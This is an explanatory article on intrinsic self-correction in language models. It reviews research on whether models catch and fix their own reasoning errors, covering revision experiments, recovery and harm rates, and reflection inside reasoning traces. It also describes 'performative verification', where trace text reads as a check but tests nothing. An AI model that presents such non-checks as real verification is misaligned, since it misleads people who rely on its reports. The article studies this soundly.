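# Intrinsic self-correction and performative verification in AI reasoning traces

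## What it means for a language model to check its own reasoning

In intrinsic self-correction, a language model finds and fixes its own error without any outside indication of whether its first attempt was right. Interest in it grew with reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. These traces often contain many lines such as "wait" and "let me double-check", which readers naturally take as signs that the model has rechecked its work. Sometimes a real correction follows. In other cases the lines are performative verification, which is text that reads as a check but does not test the result or influence the answer. The term does not imply an intent to deceive.

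### How a slip stays in the text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it takes in the question and everything it has written so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software then draws one token and adds it to the end. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, write this as a product:

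p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The procedure never changes earlier tokens, so the model can correct a wrong number only by writing more text after it.

A model asked to compute 17 × 24 might split it into 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, add the two and answer 398. But 17 × 4 is 68, so the answer should be 408. The addition is correct given what the model had already written, since 340 and 58 do make 398.

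The same thing happens in real traces. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) describes one in which the model had to find the remainder of 1024 divided by 33. The remainder is 1, but the model wrote 29. It then got three more remainders wrong and used them all in later multiplications. The final answer agreed with the trace, so a reader comparing the two would have found no contradiction.

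If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it completes t steps without error with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, it finishes a hundred-step task without error about 37% of the time, which suggests how much correcting mistakes might matter. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) present this calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, assuming a constant error rate and no self-correction, and then test the first assumption. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, and asked them on each turn to add the value of a named word to a running total. They rewrote the chat history to control how many of the model's earlier answers were wrong, and scored each turn only on whether the new addition was right, even if the previous total was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of planted errors rose, even in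 models as large as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, which were nearly perfect when the history was clean. Past errors therefore make new errors more likely, in addition to passing on a wrong number.

Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This encouraging result covers only errors in previous turns. The software had removed the earlier traces from the context, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to the old answers. An error in a trace that the model is still writing stays in the context, and later steps can refer back to it.

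The limited evidence from inside traces suggests that early errors are hard to recover from. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports, for Qwen3-8B and other models, that when the first reasoning step leads to a wrong answer, the final answer is likely to be wrong too. Question difficulty must account for some of this, since hard questions tend to produce errors in both. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) studied a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on competition mathematics. The model's errors often appeared early and then spread through steps that each followed sensibly from the one before. In some of these failures, a different continuation from the same intermediate point could still succeed.

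Language models seem to favor an answer simply because it already appears in their context. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open-weight models answered graduate-level science questions with wrong answers already in the conversation. More than 75% of their wrong choices repeated one of those answers. The experimenters had picked the wrong answers at random from the multiple-choice options, so the models were not just repeating errors they would have made anyway. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer in the context, whether it was right or wrong.

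### What a reasoning model adds

An older language model that reasons step by step usually stops once it reaches a result, while a reasoning model may continue. A candidate answer is a point in the trace where the model states an answer to the question. One trace can contain several candidate answers, with the same value or different ones. Reflection is text in which the model reviews or reconsiders its earlier reasoning. A recheck is a reflection that tests a result already obtained, rather than one that drops the current approach and tries another.

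The model can only add to its text, so it has to correct a mistake by writing more. To get from 398 to 408, it must write that 17 × 4 is 68, write the new sum, and then build on 408 while 398 remains a few lines above. The extra length of a reasoning trace gives the model room to do this, though it may not use the room that way.

### With and without outside help

In the research literature, "self-correction" covers much more than the intrinsic kind. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, uses the word for any method in which language models refine a model's responses while it is in use, and sorts the methods by where the feedback comes from. External feedback may come from a program that runs the model's code, a proof assistant, a search engine, a person, a stronger model or the correct answer itself. In intrinsic self-correction, the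 model that wrote the response also supplies the feedback.

The survey also distinguishes revising a finished response from correcting it during generation. The first studies of intrinsic self-correction mostly asked a model to revise a finished answer. Reasoning models shifted attention to correction during generation, and *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) defines intrinsic self-correction as a model revising its reasoning mid-response without external feedback.

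Experimenters can easily give a model outside help by accident. If they ask for a second attempt only on the questions the model got wrong, they have already done part of the checking by identifying the wrong answers, even if they give no hint about the mistakes.

### Detecting, locating, repairing

Suppose the model has calculated 17 × 24 as 398 and continues: "Let me double-check. 340 + 58 = 398. Yes." The addition is right, but repeating it can't reveal the error, which is in the 58 that the check takes as given. Dividing 398 by 24 would reveal that something is wrong, because the result is about 16.58 instead of 17.

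The division does not reveal what is wrong. For that the model has to go back over the two partial products and pick out 17 × 4 = 58, and only then can it put in 68 and arrive at 408. (Nor is a different route enough by itself. The last digits, 7 and 4, multiply to 28, so the product must end in 8, which 398 does.)

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, divides self-correction into three tasks. Detection means judging whether a solution to a given problem is correct. Localization means naming the step where the first error occurs in a wrong solution. Correction means producing a new solution that ends in the right answer. Li measured how three older, non-reasoning models handled their own mistakes on 500 of the harder problems from a grade-school math dataset. GPT-3.5-Turbo detected 81.5% of its wrong solutions and corrected 26.8% of them when asked to check its work. Claude 3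 Haiku detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%.

A model can correct more errors than it detects, because it may reach the right answer by working the problem again from scratch, without ever identifying a fault in the old solution. Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

A fuller measure of detection also counts false alarms. Samanta and colleagues measured both in eight open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-OSS families, using mathematics, science and common-sense questions. When the models judged their own answers in a single pass, they flagged 68.3% of the wrong ones on average and accepted 66.9% of the right ones, so about a third of the right answers went back for unnecessary revision.

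A model may fail to detect an error even when it has the knowledge to recognise it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on questions where they often committed to a wrong answer and then supported it with false claims. In a separate test, ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models treat the same error in their own output and in text from an outside source. It uses the term "blind spot" for missing errors in their own output that they correct when the errors come from outside, and its measure of this averaged 64.5%.

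Locating the error matters because it determines where the repair begins. In the experiments of Samanta and colleagues, the model identified a step as wrong, and the software cut the text off before that step and had the model continue from there. Restarting from error-free text succeeded two to four times as often as restarting from text that still contained the first error. With ordinary continuous reasoning, only 30 to 45% of restarts began from error-free text. The models tended to point too late in the text, at a consequence of the error, which in the multiplication would mean marking the final sum as wrong and leaving the 58 in place. When the software made them write one self-contained step at a time, 60 to 80% of restarts began from error-free text. Three stronger models, not human markers, supplied the reference locations of the errors, so these figures are better for comparing the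 two formats than as absolute scores.

A poor guess at an error's location may be worse than none. When Li passed the models' own guesses back to them as hints, the correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 29.1% to 12.8% for Claude 3 Haiku. The rate rose for the third model, DeepSeek-Chat, but that model had made only 30 errors.

A model can also repair an error without visibly diagnosing it. In an example from *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash received a chain of reasoning with a planted arithmetic error and reached the right answer without naming the error. Measuring self-correction by counting the word "wait" may therefore miss some corrections.

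### The ways an answer can change

An alternative is to ignore the wording and compare each candidate answer with the next. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, sort the reflections between them into five types. In terms of the multiplication:

| From one candidate answer to the next | Example | Kind of reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 408, then 408 | Confirmatory |
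| Wrong to the same wrong | 398, then 398 | Confirmatory |
| Wrong to a different wrong | 398, then 418 | Neither |
| Wrong to right | 398, then 408 | Corrective |
| Right to wrong | 408, then 398 | Neither |

The classification is unambiguous because it uses only the model's answers and an answer key, but for the same reason it doesn't measure the quality of the check. Re-adding 340 and 58 counts as confirmatory, and so does a careful division that confirms a correct 408, though only the division could have exposed the mistake in the 58. Similarly, a change from wrong to right may come from a good test or a lucky second attempt.

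Comparing only the first answer with the last gives two summary figures. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right after revision, and the harm rate is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. If a model starts with a share a of its answers right, revision changes its accuracy by

(1 − a) × recovery rate − a × harm rate

so the better a model is to begin with, the more the harm rate weighs. When Samanta and colleagues let models act on a single judgement of their own answers, the procedure fixed 6.2% of the wrong answers and broke 10.9% of the right ones. At those rates revision helps only a model that starts with fewer than about 36% of its answers right. One that starts at 80% would lose some 7.5 percentage points.

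### The "aha moment"

The belief that reasoning models do better than this owes a lot to one example. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, a report on two reasoning models. DeepSeek trained one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the model receives a reward for good outputs. The reward depended on giving a correct final answer and following a set format. Nobody had given the model examples of reflection to copy, but reflection appeared in its traces as training went on.

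DeepSeek's report includes part of a trace in which an intermediate version of the model tries to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides, rearranges and squares again to get a fourth-degree equation. After a gap in the printed text, the model writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then writes that it will re-evaluate the problem step by step, returns to the original equation and squares both sides. DeepSeek presented this as the model learning to rethink its initial approach, and called it an aha moment for the researchers as well.

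The passage is weak evidence of self-correction. The algebra before the interruption is correct, and the lines after it repeat the same first steps. The model had good reason to be careful, since squaring an equation can introduce false solutions. But the excerpt ends before the model reaches an answer, so it shows the model returning to its work but does not show whether it found anything.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version published in Nature that September, print the same trace and describe the aha moment as a sudden increase in the use of "wait" during reflections. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, peer reviewers' comments led the team to cut back on anthropomorphic descriptions, but the aha moment stayed in. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*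 (2025) had already noted that reconsideration in these traces often begins with "wait" or "alternatively".

Over the training run described in the January report, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, while its traces grew longer and more reflective. The added reflection may not have caused the higher score. The model might have been catching more of its errors, or it might have been making fewer errors while also picking up a habit of writing "wait".

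d'Aliberti and Ribeiro put the question directly and asked whether changes of course in the middle of a trace make the answer more accurate. Their first answer, mostly from small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models that they had trained on mathematics, crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, was that such changes are rare and seldom help. But they were looking for changes of strategy. A model that divides 398 by 24, finds the slip and corrects it has not changed its strategy at all, so their result leaves open how often an ordinary recheck catches an error.

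## Asking a model to revise a finished answer

The simplest test of intrinsic self-correction uses three calls to the same model. In the first, the model answers a question. In the second, it critiques that answer. In the third, it answers the question again, given the critique, and the new answer replaces the old one. Some experimenters combine the critique and revision into one call, and some run several rounds.

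*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples from GPT-3.5-Turbo. In one, the model had to calculate the cost of $2 party bags for 16 invited guests, at 0.75 bags per guest because a quarter of them will not come. It subtracted the absent quarter, multiplied the remainder by 0.75 as well, and answered $18. The next instruction was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The model wrongly replied that its mistake was the 0.75 figure, which the question supplies. It then multiplied 16 by three quarters to get 12 bags and reached the right answer, $24. In the other example, the model had correctly calculated that a month of yogurt costs $75. After the same instruction, it said it had made a mistake and gave a wrong answer.

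### The 2023 experiments

Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of this procedure on four non-reasoning models of the time. They used GSM8K (grade-school math word problems), CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts, which the models had to answer from memory). The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Test | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 |
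|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonsenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
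| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | CommonsenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Accuracy fell in all ten rows. Some of the drops are tiny. GPT-4-Turbo's loss of 1.5 points on GSM8K amounts to three questions, because every model except GPT-3.5-Turbo answered only 200 questions from each of GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. But Llama 2 lost 25.5 points on GSM8K, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on CommonsenseQA nearly halved. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5-Turbo kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than corrected a mistake.

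### Where the earlier gains had come from

These results contradicted several papers that had reported large improvements from self-correction, some on the same tests. Huang and colleagues traced the difference to how those experiments were set up.

Two of the earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion, compared each answer with the answer key and stopped revising as soon as it was right. When Huang and colleagues applied the same rule, GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA, and GPT-4 rose from 49% to 59% on HotpotQA. Because the rule prevents right answers from being revised, the harm rate is zero and accuracy cannot fall. In a multiple-choice test, each request to try again also signals that the last choice was wrong, which leaves fewer options to pick from. The rule has little practical use, because anyone who already has the answer key does not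 need the model to solve the problem.

In other cases the first prompt was poor. In the Self-Refine method, a model repeatedly critiques and rewrites its own output. The paper that introduced it included a task of writing text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly say that the text had to use all of them, while the feedback prompt asked the model to find the missing ones. In that paper, coverage of the concepts rose from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues added one sentence to the first prompt, asking for a paragraph that includes all the concepts, and GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 81.8% on its first attempt. Self-correction then lowered coverage to 75.1%.

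Kamoi and colleagues surveyed work up to May 2024 and found the same two problems across the field. They report that, for some tasks, the worked examples in Self-Refine's first prompt contained wrong target labels, while the revision prompt had correct instructions. They also criticise studies of removing toxic language that had not initially told the model to avoid it. They concluded that no major study had shown prompted self-correction working on general tasks under fair conditions.

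The survey made exceptions for tasks where checking is much easier than answering. Given a list of politicians born in New York, the model can verify each name separately. In the Game of 24, where a player must combine four numbers to make 24, anyone can check a proposed solution by doing the arithmetic. The survey also found wide agreement that models revise well when they get reliable external feedback, and that training on large amounts of feedback data helps. It therefore identified producing good feedback as the bottleneck.

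### The condition for a gain

The formula given earlier for the change in accuracy also shows how high the recovery rate must be for revision to help. With p for the share of first answers that are right, h for the harm rate and r for the recovery rate:

final accuracy = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r

This is greater than p only if (1 − p)r is greater than ph, or, dividing both sides by h(1 − p),

r / h > p / (1 − p)

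Suppose a model starts at 80% accuracy, then spoils 5% of its right answers and repairs 15% of its wrong ones. Its final accuracy is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.79. Accuracy falls by a point even though the repair rate is three times the spoiling rate, because the model began with four right answers for every wrong one. To break even, the ratio of the repair rate to the spoiling rate must be 1 for a model that starts at 50%, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. A strong model must therefore very rarely change a right answer if revision is to help. An experiment that stops revision once the answer is right removes this requirement.

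The condition also helps explain figures that look impressive on their own. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called CorrectBench and measured both rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet using Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes checking questions about its answer and then answers them. Over three tests, the model repaired 40.8% of its wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones, which Tie and colleagues count as a success. The gains implied by each test's own rates varied widely. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude's baseline was 32% and the implied gain was about 19 points. On HotpotQA and on AQUA, a reasoning test, its baselines were 88% and 81%, and the implied gains were about 0.2 points each.

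### Newer models, mixed results

In CorrectBench, Chain-of-Verification and Self-Refine each raised the average score across models by 5 to 6 points on GSM8K and by around 20 on GPQA. Reflexion without its external tools lowered the GSM8K average by almost 19 points, and RCI barely changed it. The GPQA gain calls for caution because the average score before any correction was 18.6%, below the 25% that random guessing would score on the usual four-option version of the test. Part of the gain may come from fixing bad first attempts, as it did in the concept-writing task. The samples were also small, at roughly 100 questions per dataset.

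*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, September 2026) is the largest recent comparison. It covers 29 open-weight models on GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from given correlations). Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test. Accuracy fell most often on BoolQ, for 20 of 28 models.

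Llama-3.1-8B gained the most on GSM8K, rising 25.5 points from 17.4% to 43.0%. It corrected 381 wrong answers and spoiled 44 right ones. Those 44 were 19.1% of the answers it had first got right, a rate that would greatly lower the score of a model that started high. Tie and colleagues measured the same model at 81.6% on GSM8K without revision, so something in Zhang's set-up made the first answers very poor. Even the revised answers were only about half as accurate as an ordinary first attempt. Several other models in the comparison had similarly low starting scores on GSM8K, so the gains there are weak evidence about what happens when a model revises its best effort.

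Zhang's results for reasoning models start from stronger baselines. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained 6.5 points on GSM8K, correcting 48.1% of its wrong answers and changing 4.2% of its right answers to wrong ones. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which began with 1,220 of 1,319 right, corrected 27 answers and made 31 right answers wrong. Its recovery rate was nearly 11 times its harm rate, but at that starting accuracy it needed a ratio above 12 to improve. About half of Phi's first traces had also hit a length limit before the model finished reasoning, so it used some of its second attempts to finish rather than to check its work.

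A more favorable picture comes from Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, published in June. They deliberately chose tasks where they expected revision to be useful. In one, the model had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only means putting them into the formula. All five models improved:

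| Model | First answer (%) | After revision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0 | 100 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview changed no right answers to wrong ones here, and the other three models changed very few. This is solid evidence that current models can correct themselves without help when the problem comes with its own test. It fits the exceptions Kamoi and colleagues had made two years earlier. Stav and colleagues also found that gains on BBEH, a difficult reasoning benchmark, were larger for sub-tasks whose answers were easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65). This figure is rough because two other language models scored the sub-tasks for verifiability.

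On other tasks, accuracy could rise even when a model changed many of its right answers to wrong ones. DeepSeek V3.1 went from 13.5% to 20% on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, but it changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 17% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose only because so few of its first answers were right. This looks more like answering the questions afresh than finding mistakes.

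### Failing to find the error

The best-supported explanation is that models cannot reliably tell which of their answers are wrong, or where. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding errors separately from fixing them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically. For four of the tasks, people marked the first faulty step, and they agreed with each other almost perfectly. Language models did much worse at this. The best, GPT-4, identified the right step, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9% of cases.

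Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the true location of its first mistake. Software deleted the faulty step, had the model write a different one, and let it continue from there. This repaired between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. As a control, restarting from a random step repaired between 5% and 22%. So a fair part of the benefit came from trying again, but using the true location at least doubled the repairs in three of the five tasks and raised them by about 70% in the other two.

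Even perfect information about the location did not guarantee a gain, since a solution can contain a faulty step and still reach the right answer. In a task that involves tracking objects as people swap them, the method repaired 43.9% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones. Tyen and colleagues calculate that these rates would lift a model from 50% to 68.6% but pull one at 99% down to 92.8%. (The harm rate rests on 45 right answers, of which the model spoiled three.)

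Later work suggests that models still had difficulty locating errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle to find the first error in a student's solution even when given a correct reference solution. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed small models, of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the right answer to each question they had got wrong. Each model then wrote itself a hint that did not reveal the answer, and tried the question again with only the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points, and reasoning models did no better than the others. The gain was small even though the models retried only questions they had failed, and so could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and many of them contained repetition or invented continuations of the problem.

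### Do better models correct less?

In the experiment described earlier, DeepSeek-Chat solved 94% of the problems but corrected only 5 of its 30 errors, or 16.7%. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku each solved about two thirds of the problems and corrected 27% and 29% of their errors. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox and proposes that a stronger model already avoids the easy slips, so the errors it still makes are deeper. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's errors, while 77% of DeepSeek-Chat's were misreadings of the problem or faults of logic, which rechecking the arithmetic won't fix.

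The idea is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With only 30 errors, the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-Chat runs from 6% to 35% and contains both of the other models' rates. The models also classified their own errors, a task very similar to the one they are bad at. Results from Stav and colleagues are mixed. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, their strongest model, repaired about 9% of its errors on BBEH's open-ended questions, the smallest share of any model, but 25% on the multiple-choice questions, more than three of the four weaker models did.

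Li tested revision only on wrong answers, so the experiment has no harm rate, but the gain condition gives the harm rate below which each model would gain accuracy. At their measured recovery rates, GPT-3.5-Turbo would gain if it spoiled fewer than about 14% of its right answers, and DeepSeek-Chat if it spoiled fewer than about 1%. A strong model can therefore lose accuracy from revision even if there is no paradox.

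### Prompts that imply a mistake

Asking a model to find problems suggests that there are some. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings on Llama 2, which started at 62% on GSM8K. After one round in which the prompt asked it to report any serious problems, it scored 43.5%, even though the prompt also said that the answer might be correct. With a plain request to verify the answer and explain, it scored 58%. The plain request also did the least harm to GPT-4-Turbo, lowering its GSM8K score by half a point, or one question out of 200, and none of the wordings produced a gain.

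Zhang compared five instructions on BoolQ, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to change it. The comparison used 11 models and the same first answers for each instruction. All five instructions lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, and stronger pressure to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues, by contrast, that self-correction works if the prompt is unbiased and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, is zero. Those conditions probably help, but they are not always enough. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 at zero temperature, and both lost accuracy under all three wordings.

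Discouraging changes doesn't solve the problem either. In some math runs, Zhang told the model to keep its answer unless it could identify a concrete contradiction. With this instruction, OLMo-3-7B kept all 533 of its right answers but fixed none of its 786 failures. By contrast, Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue on about 99% of turns in Codenames, a game of giving one-word clues, and its score fell.

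Zhang also used a small classifier to predict whether a revision would be worth requesting, based only on signals from the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. The classifier must be trained on questions with known answers, and Zhang could not confirm for every run that these were different from the test questions, so the 86.0% figure is provisional.

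### Revision against fresh attempts

Critiquing and rewriting an answer requires the model to generate extra text. It could instead use that text for repeated sampling, also known as self-consistency, where it answers the same question several times from scratch and the most common answer is chosen. Independent attempts that succeed agree, while those that fail tend to fail in different ways. A fresh attempt also doesn't have the old answer in its context.

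In an early comparison, Huang and colleagues tested debate, in which copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers, against a simple vote over independent answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 83.0% on GSM8K by debating, which took nine responses in total, while a vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, matched token use more exactly. He counted every token each method generated, including critiques, and compared the method's accuracy with that of repeated sampling at the same number of tokens. He tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, none of them reasoning models, on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Self-Refine ran three rounds of critique and rewriting.

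| Model and test | One solution (%) | Self-Refine (%) | Repeated sampling at Self-Refine's cost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

In five of the six cases, Self-Refine was exactly as accurate as a single step-by-step solution but generated about five or six times as much text. Repeated sampling was more accurate than Self-Refine in all six, although with 150 questions only three of the differences are statistically significant. The full set of 36 comparisons also covered planning, debate and other methods. No method did reliably better than repeated sampling in any of them, and in ten the method did reliably worse.

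Reflexion failed in a different way. It prompts the model to check its own answer and retries only if the model marks it incorrect. The 1.5B model marked all its answers correct, including 39 wrong ones on GSM8K and 81 on MATH-500, so Reflexion never retried. When Mirzaei forced retries, the 7B model scored 63.3% on MATH-500, compared with 73.5% for repeated sampling with the same amount of compute.

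Mirzaei also tested the model's judgement on its own. The model wrote eight solutions to each question and picked the one it thought best, and Mirzaei compared its pick with a vote, meaning the most common answer among the same eight. The vote did better by 5 to 17 points for the two smaller models. For the 7B model the gap was 2 points or less, too small to distinguish from zero, so larger models may judge their own solutions well enough to match or beat a vote. Voting also needs short answers that a program can compare, which makes it harder to use on an essay or a proof. Stav and colleagues did not test repeated sampling, so it is unknown whether using the same extra tokens that way would have matched revision on the logic formulas, where revision worked best.

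## How often reflection inside a trace changes the answer

Reasoning models often start revising without being asked. Scoring the successive candidate answers in a trace shows how much this revision changes the answer.

### The first answer usually stands

In October 2025 Kang and colleagues applied their classification of reflections to eight open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model wrote 3,427 traces on mathematics problems: 32 for each of the 60 problems in the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME), four for each of 83 problems from the easier AMC, and one for each problem in Olympiad Bench and MATH-500.

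To find the candidate answers, they numbered the lines of each trace and gave it, along with the problem, to another language model, gpt-oss-120b. The model listed every line that stated an answer, or a value one trivial step away from an answer, without judging correctness. A program then compared the listed answers with the answer key. Restatements counted, so a trace that reaches 408 and has "therefore, 408" two lines later contains two candidate answers with a confirmatory reflection between them.

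Human checkers accepted 94% of 426 candidates taken from 100 traces. They saw only lines the extractor had picked out, so they could not tell how many it had missed. Reassuringly, a different extractor model and a differently worded prompt placed the first candidate at about the same point in the traces.

In all eight models, over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and corrective ones usually made up less than 2%. Many reflections had nothing to correct because the answer before them was already right. The accuracies below are averages over the five tests.

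| Model | First candidate right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Gain (points) | Tokens after first candidate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8 | 81.2 | 2.4 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5 | 64.4 | 2.9 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3 | 65.1 | 2.8 | 17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 | 84.7 | 3.5 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8 | 81.4 | 1.6 | 25 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3 | 82.4 | 3.1 | 21 |
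| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 3.0 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 1.5 | 30 |

Kang and colleagues report that reflection raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and used 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens. The percentages in the last column, calculated from their average token counts, are somewhat lower, at 15% to 41%. By either measure, the models wrote a lot of text for a small improvement, and some wrote far more than others. Magistral wrote about 6,500 tokens after its first candidate answer and gained 3.0 points, while gpt-oss-20b wrote about 1,000 and gained 3.1. Still, Qwen3-8B's 3.5-point gain is not trivial, since it equals nearly a fifth of that model's wrong first answers.

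### Stopping at the first answer

If reflection adds so little, software could end the trace once an answer appears. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers as Qwen3-8B generated them, and stopped the reasoning at the first one. In a selective version, a second small model used only the problem to predict whether reflection was likely to correct anything. If so, Qwen3-8B was allowed to continue to its third candidate.

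| Test | Full trace: accuracy (%) | Stop at first: accuracy (%) | Stop at first: tokens saved (%) | Selective stop: accuracy (%) | Selective stop: tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.1 | 77.9 | 28.7 | 79.6 | 21.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8 | 65.0 | 23.2 | 65.8 | 21.7 |
| AMC | 93.0 | 90.0 | 36.5 | 89.4 | 34.1 |
| MATH-500 | 97.4 | 94.4 | 49.4 | 96.0 | 37.6 |
| Olympiad Bench | 80.2 | 76.9 | 28.4 | 78.4 | 19.1 |
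| Average | 84.7 | 80.9 | 29.9 | 81.8 | 24.5 |

The selective version saved about a quarter of the tokens but lost 2.9 points of accuracy, most of the 3.5 points that reflection had added. A more cautious setting saved 12.0% of tokens and lost one point, while the most aggressive saved 40.7% and lost about eight.

Accuracy after stopping at the first candidate sometimes differed from the accuracy of the first candidates themselves. On Olympiad Bench, 72.7% of Qwen3-8B's first candidates were right, but the stopped model scored 76.9%. The detector may have missed some first candidates. The model also writes a final response after its trace ends, where it may finish or reformat an incomplete answer. On AIME 2024, 81.7% of first candidates were right, but the stopped model scored 77.9%, perhaps because the detector sometimes stopped the trace before the model had reached an answer.

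Differences between the tests also hint that some "corrections" change the form of the answer. Averaged over the eight models, the final answer beat the first candidate by 6.0 points on Olympiad Bench and 3.8 on MATH-500, but by only 0.6 on AIME 2024 and the AMC. AIME answers are whole numbers, which are hard to write in the wrong form, while answers on Olympiad Bench and MATH-500 can be fractions, formulas or lists of solutions.

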